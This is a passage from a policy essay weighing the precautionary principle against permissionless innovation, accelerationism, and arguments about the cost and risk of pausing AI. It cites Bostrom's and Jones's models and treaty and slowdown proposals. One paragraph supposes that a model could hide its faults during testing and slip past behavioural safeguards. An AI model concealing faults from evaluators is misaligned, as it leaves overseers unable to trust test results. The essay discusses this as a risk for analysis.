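Fuller avoids the difficulty by denying that ruin is possible. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he argues that humans are too weak to build a weapon that could annihilate everyone, and resilient enough to recover from any errors they make. He recommends the approach of the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who planned how to rebuild after a nuclear war that killed perhaps a quarter to half of humanity. Survivors might even benefit from starting again with knowledge of their predecessors' mistakes, as late-industrialising countries did.

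If Fuller were right about human weakness, Read's 2014 rule would hardly ever apply. But Fuller gives little evidence for this claim. Humanity's recovery from every past disaster is weak support, for the same reason that life's long survival is. Planning to recover from a catastrophe is sensible and compatible with trying to prevent one.

Read names Fuller, the environmental writer Mark Lynas and mainstream economics as able representatives of the "Promethean" side, which wants humanity to go on seizing powers from the gods. He doesn't discuss Fuller's arguments in that essay. His disagreement with the Prometheans also extends beyond AI, because he thinks endless economic growth is impossible.

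### Innovation by default as policy

The policy analyst Adam Thierer has turned the same idea into a proposal to govern AI through permissionless innovation, which means allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog, he argues that engineers improve their designs by studying failures, and that a rule against failing stops them from learning. He adds that regulators who act early will miss harms that nobody foresaw.

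Thierer would, however, accept the most extreme precautionary controls for harms that are, among other things, highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and he thinks autonomous weapons already qualify. He concedes Read's main point in principle, but he still expects critics to prove the danger with a proper risk analysis, so the two would disagree about most AI systems.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, calls its version the "innovation principle". In the foundation's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Castro and McLaughlin (2019) argued that most innovations benefit society and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should encourage them and add targeted rules where needed. They dismissed Elon Musk's warnings about AI as "nonsense". They also opposed a ban on autonomous weapons,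 partly because military money pays for research with civilian uses.

Castro and McLaughlin make an exception for nuclear power, where a mistake could be catastrophic. Taleb and colleagues, who wrote the stricter rule, exempted small-scale nuclear power from it because accidents there stay local. People who accept an exception for catastrophes can therefore still disagree about which technologies it covers. A claim about most innovations also cannot show that a particular one is safe, especially in a fat-tailed domain.

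Read and O'Riordan attack the innovation principle because it weighs benefits only against known harm, and much of the harm they worry about is unknown when a product first appears. They also deny that precaution hinders invention. Governments removed lead from petrol before the evidence was complete, and the change may have had unexpected benefits, possibly including less crime. Precaution worked in that case, but the example is a poor guide to stopping a new technology because refiners could make petrol without lead.

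In *Law Proofing the Future*, a recent case for regulatory restraint, the legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues that ordinary law on fraud, injury and contract can already handle AI, and that hurried statutes tend to protect large companies. He cites a Mississippi law requiring social media platforms to check users' ages, which led the small network Bluesky to leave the state.

More, Thierer and Dickinson all rely heavily on courts to make people pay for the damage they cause. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company careful, but a company can't lose more than it is worth. A developer that could lose at most $1 billion has the same financial reason to avoid a $1 billion accident as a $1 trillion one. Compulsory insurance would help with large disasters, though no insurer could pay for the largest.

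### Accelerationism

Accelerationists go beyond a presumption in favor of innovation and think people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen lists the precautionary principle among the enemies and blames it for holding back nuclear power. He also compares preventable deaths from slowing AI to murder. *Effective obfuscation*, a critical essay from Citation Needed, describes the movement's core belief as the view that the possible gains far outweigh the risks.

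Guillaume Verdon, who started the effective accelerationism movement under the name Beff Jezos, believes that thermodynamics favors civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should help this process along. But people have no reason to assist a process just because nature tends toward it. Even if the physics were right, the process might favor machines that replace people.

Both men have money at stake. Andreessen invests in technology companies, and Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), an article friendly to the movement, mentions that Verdon founded an AI company, Extropic. Their interests are a reason to check their claims, but not to reject them. More makes the reverse accusation that established businesses use precaution to keep out competitors, which can also be true.

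Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* (2025) criticises effective accelerationism for presenting only two choices, "accelerate or die". Max More avoids that mistake. Mindplex's reporter on the 2026 debate, who belongs to the "hardline pro-AI camp", offers a more recent defence of rapid progress, suggesting that some misalignment between people and machines may drive progress, as it does between people. The comparison depends on neither side being able to overpower the other.

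### Learning from mistakes

Read's allies and opponents both see value in trial and error. Taleb and colleagues argued in 2014 that it produces progress as long as the mistakes stay small. Thierer approvingly quotes the writer Virginia Postrel, who calls mistakes "the correctable by-products of experimentation". More gives similar examples. Doctors discovered some blood groups only by giving transfusions. After a patient died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, More complains, regulators set the whole field back by years when they could have improved consent and safeguards. The harm to patients was terrible, but it could not spread, so Read's rule against ruin wouldn't have forbidden the research.

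Read and O'Riordan go further where the harm might spread. They say in a note that if nobody can test a technology safely, people should wait, because the test itself would be reckless. They admit that this leaves open how anyone could do the testing. The problem is severe for AI because developers can't find out what a model does without building it. They can test it in isolation first, but that works only if the model behaves the same way after release.

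More's rule about reviewing decisions favors caution with AI models, because restricting a model is easier to reverse than releasing one. A government could restrict a model now and look again in two years, but once a developer publishes the files that run a model, anyone can keep a copy. Restrictions can also outlive their purpose, however. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated.

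Thierer expects most failures of AI to be mundane, and for most uses he is probably right. A driverless car that misreads a junction may kill someone, but the harm stays local and engineers can correct the software. Read's 2014 rule would leave such cars to ordinary regulation, so the dispute is about the most capable systems.

The participants in the 2026 debate disagreed about those. Mindplex reports that Yudkowsky's opponents defended a "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards catch errors that others miss. That could keep mistakes small enough to learn from if the safeguards fail independently. Five safeguards that each miss one error in ten would together miss only one in 100,000 if their failures were independent, but one in ten if they all missed the same errors.

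Yudkowsky calls today's language models black boxes because nobody can look inside one and work out why it acts as it does. Mindplex's reporter replies that people are black boxes to one another too, but a society can usually survive an unpleasant surprise from one person. Trial and error also depends on people seeing their mistakes. A model that hid its faults during testing could get past every safeguard that relies on watching its behavior. Developers could then record many trials as successes and draw the wrong conclusion from each one.

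## Whether a pause costs too much or moves the danger elsewhere

If developers can't safely learn from mistakes with the most capable systems, they could wait until they know more. Critics object that people will die during the wait whom advanced AI would have saved. They also argue that a pause only moves the danger to less careful developers or to a later date.

### What a year of delay costs

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will die without it. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, and writers who liken AI development to Russian roulette. He does not cite Read.

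Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If a superintelligence would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would be about as bad for people alive today as a 0.75% chance of extinction, because the average person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. For them, the delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk of extinction from AI by more than about 0.75 percentage points.

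This example favors haste. It assumes that AI would prevent every accident and murder as well as every disease and reach everyone at once, and that no other medical advance would save anyone in the meantime. It also leaves out the risk that remains after the delay. If AI still had a 20% chance of killing everyone, people who died waiting would have lost only an 80% chance of being saved, and the threshold would fall to 0.6 points.

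Counting future generations changes the result much more. Suppose 100 billion people will be born if humanity survives, a number invented for illustration. Extinction would then mean the loss of about 108 billion lives instead of 8 billion, and a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by only 0.06 percentage points. Bostrom deliberately considers only existing people. He notes that his 2003 work found that even very long delays could be best if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

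His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. In the model, people have 40 years left on average without it and about 1,400 if they survive its launch and keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching gives them a longer expected life if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone, so it does for any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

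A pause is temporary, so Bostrom's models of timing are more relevant. In these models, safety research gradually reduces the risk, and waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls fast enough to make up for the deaths in the meantime. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay in Bostrom's tables is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

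These delays are probably too short. Bostrom turns 40 remaining years of life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, more than three times the 0.75% implied by his own figure for daily deaths. The two rates differ because most people die near the end of their 40 years rather than evenly throughout. With 0.75% in his formula, the eight-month delay becomes about 11 years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people alive now will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years.

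Bostrom's practical advice is also milder than readers might expect from his 97% figure. He would move quickly until developers can build such a system, then pause briefly before releasing it, because researchers learn most from studying the system itself. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Read would probably object that a system capable of causing ruin is already dangerous in the laboratory.

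The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to Bostrom in *Full speed ahead!*, criticizing him for leaving out future generations and saying nothing about consent. Häggström guesses that few people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree first, but not everyone, since requiring unanimity would amount to a ban. Bostrom's own analysis gives a reason to ask them, because he finds that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch than young and comfortable ones.

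### Wealth and longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a chance of extinction a society should accept in return for AI's benefits. He imagines an AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-off chance of killing everyone. The acceptable risk depends on risk aversion, which in his model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When risk aversion is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When it is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and even infinite wealth adds little to an already comfortable life.

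The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting in his model.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Jones finds the results for low risk aversion unappealing. At higher levels of risk aversion, wealth alone justifies only a small risk of extinction, but longer lives justify a large one. A lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both make people more likely to stay alive, so the ceiling on the value of wealth doesn't apply.

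In the case of infinite consumption and a risk aversion of 3, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 2.6% to 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives. If AI halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from about 27% to 91%, because all the later generations would live longer too. But this compares using AI now with never using it. If people could adopt it safely ten years later, nearly all of those later generations would still live longer. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while the risk can still be reduced. Houlden's extension of Jones's model includes pauses, and in its corrected code, some pause is best for certain parameter values.

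Jones also treats the certain death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, since each person's chance of dying is the same. He admits that many people would disagree, and Taleb and colleagues do, arguing that complete destruction is more than ten times as bad as the destruction of a tenth. This can be true even if extinction isn't infinitely bad, because the survivors of a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity could rebuild and have children. Whether extinction is worse in this way is probably the main disagreement between Read and people who measure the harm of delay in lives lost.

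### Famine and the search for a safer route

Taleb and colleagues said that relying on genetically modified crops to prevent famine was like playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. Their comparison depended on safer remedies being available. They calculated that the corn America turned into ethanol, over 40% of its corn crop, could feed two-thirds of a billion people. They argued that when simpler means would solve a problem, a new technology adds a chance of disaster for little extra benefit.

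Bostrom rejects the comparison with roulette because people who don't build a superintelligence aren't safe either. Whether building one is more like playing roulette for money or having risky heart surgery depends on whether there are other ways to get the same benefit. A poor person has other ways to get money, but a patient with a failing heart may have no other treatment. World hunger is closer to the poor person's case because there are other ways to feed people, while old age is closer to the patient's because nobody has a cure for it.

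Narrow AI systems might provide some of the health benefits expected from a general system. Jones mentions that researchers already use AI for protein folding and drug discovery. If such tools halved the death rate by themselves, a general system would add less. With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula would then put the acceptable risk of adding the general system at about 4%, instead of 29%.

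Bostrom agrees that treatments for aging would justify a much longer wait, and that specialized AI might produce them. He calculates that if people expected the rate of age-related decline to fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year wait would carry less risk of death than ten years at today's rates. But he doubts that AI short of full general intelligence would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then time to reach most of the world. The safer route of developing treatments with specialized AI is therefore plausible but unproven, and the case for waiting would be much stronger if governments funded this work during a pause.

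### How a pause could move the danger

Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that a moratorium would make catastrophe more likely. She was criticizing pause campaigners in general, including the Future of Life Institute, and put the burden of proof on them because governments don't pause most new technologies. She thought countries would refuse to join or would cheat because the economic and military gains from AI would be so large. She expected the least careful researchers to move to countries without a pause, or work for them remotely, and illegal laboratories to spend less on safety than legal ones.

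Belrose also thought that safety research would stagnate if researchers could test their ideas only on models like GPT-4. That objection is weaker now, because a pause beginning in late 2026 would let them study far more capable models. It still applies to dangers that appear only in systems nobody has built yet.

Belrose also worried that AI would improve suddenly when a pause ended. The computing power a dollar buys had been doubling about every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments lifted the pause all at once, developers could use that power immediately, and people would have less time to notice and correct faults than if AI had improved steadily. A gradual end would help, but she doubted that politicians would manage one.

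Heninger (2023), in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, looked for similar jumps elsewhere and found none. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a hardware shortage as a reason not to expect one. A commenter objects that chips would keep improving. If three new generations each quadrupled performance during a three-year pause, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing power. The size of any jump therefore depends partly on whether a pause reduces investment in chips. A pause probably would, since AI companies would have less reason to buy them, though chips have many other uses.

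A pause could also prolong other dangers. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, argues that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, and to increase it otherwise. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% chance of ruin each year from other causes, such as engineered pathogens, which a safe superintelligence would remove. A ten-year delay would then add about one percentage point of risk. To be worthwhile, it would have to cut the risk from AI by about one point, say from 10% to 9%.

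By the earlier calculation, the same ten-year pause would harm existing people far more, about as much as a 7% chance of extinction. Read's rule concerns the survival of the whole system, so the one-point figure is the relevant one for him, and safety research could much more easily reduce the risk by that amount. But the 0.1% yearly risk is only an illustration, and a pause might itself raise it. Bostrom warns that people would remain exposed to the misuse of existing AI, that military projects might continue under an exemption, and that a failed agreement could start a conflict.

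Belrose opposes even a successful global pause because she thinks enforcing it would take institutions powerful enough to risk permanent tyranny. Taleb and colleagues prefer removing a danger to adding a safeguard, which raises a similar problem. Halting AI development seems to remove a danger, but it would also add a large, worldwide inspection system. By Taleb and colleagues' own reasoning, the designers of that system would have to show that it couldn't cause harm on the same scale.

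### Proposals for a verified halt or slowdown

Campaigners who want a halt mostly agree that one country can't achieve much alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Soares leads, and propose an agreement headed by the United States and China. The agreement would put into practice the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

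The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is strict, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that many. Inspectors would check how owners use their chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, so governments would also restrict some research.

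Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up some of AI's benefits, create some risk of authoritarian control and end America's lead. They also say that the political will for it doesn't exist. They defend the plan by comparing AI with other industries, where governments take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely than extinction from AI, which many experts put at 10%. This argument doesn't depend on Read's claim that ruin is infinitely bad.

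The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, wants a slowdown instead of a pause. Its July 2026 proposal, *AI 2040*, describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look*, several companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and openly, and Kokotajlo wants them to disclose everything except the files that run their models.

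Kokotajlo responded to the objection about lost benefits in an interview with Semafor, saying that people must avoid the risks if they want to enjoy the growth. In the group's scenario, they would give up little of that growth. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of the proposal, says the economy would still roughly double every year. If AI also improved medicine that quickly, far fewer people would die because of a ten-year delay than the simple calculation implies. But a slowdown that permits such powerful systems is riskier than a halt. *Superintelligence soon*, a pro-innovation article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, dismisses the scenario because it considers a key premise absurd.

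These groups reached their conclusions separately from Read and his collaborators. Taleb and his other co-authors applied their rule to crops and reactors. Read doubts that anyone will build the superintelligence that the two proposals are meant to delay, and his worry about "Stupid AI" would also call for limits on existing systems, which Scher and colleagues would leave in use.

### Competition and restraint in 2026

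How quickly China could overtake the United States during an American pause depends partly on computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centers, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Although this compares only two sites, it suggests that Chinese companies would struggle to match the largest American projects soon.

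Chinese AI companies may depend on American progress. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that one American official considers this the main reason the gap between American and Chinese models has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. If the official is right, an American pause would slow Chinese companies too, because they would soon have nothing better to copy. That would weaken the claim that a pause merely hands the lead to a rival. But Chinese companies could still catch up with existing models, so a long pause would still need China's agreement.

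American companies provide mixed evidence about voluntary restraint. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This shows that a company can hold back a model despite strong competition. But OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and withholding one product is much easier than stopping development.

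Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally in February 2026. The Next Web reported in November that critics had cited this decision in a public statement calling the company unsafe. The decision fits the view that companies won't stop alone while their rivals continue, though it doesn't show that they would refuse a shared limit. In July, according to the think tank IFP, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

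On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Laboratories would agree on the limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, The Next Web reported. This would put the burden of proof on developers, as Read wants, but through an agreement among companies. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied in December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. If he is right, a company could stay within the limits while its models became more dangerous.

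Governments could require a pause at home while they negotiate. In August, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested a temporary ban on improving the most capable models, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce it would be to make companies spend all their computing power on running existing models. But by November the AI Futures Project expected an intelligence explosion in 2027, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. A treaty requiring the United States and China to inspect each other's chips could easily still be under negotiation by then.
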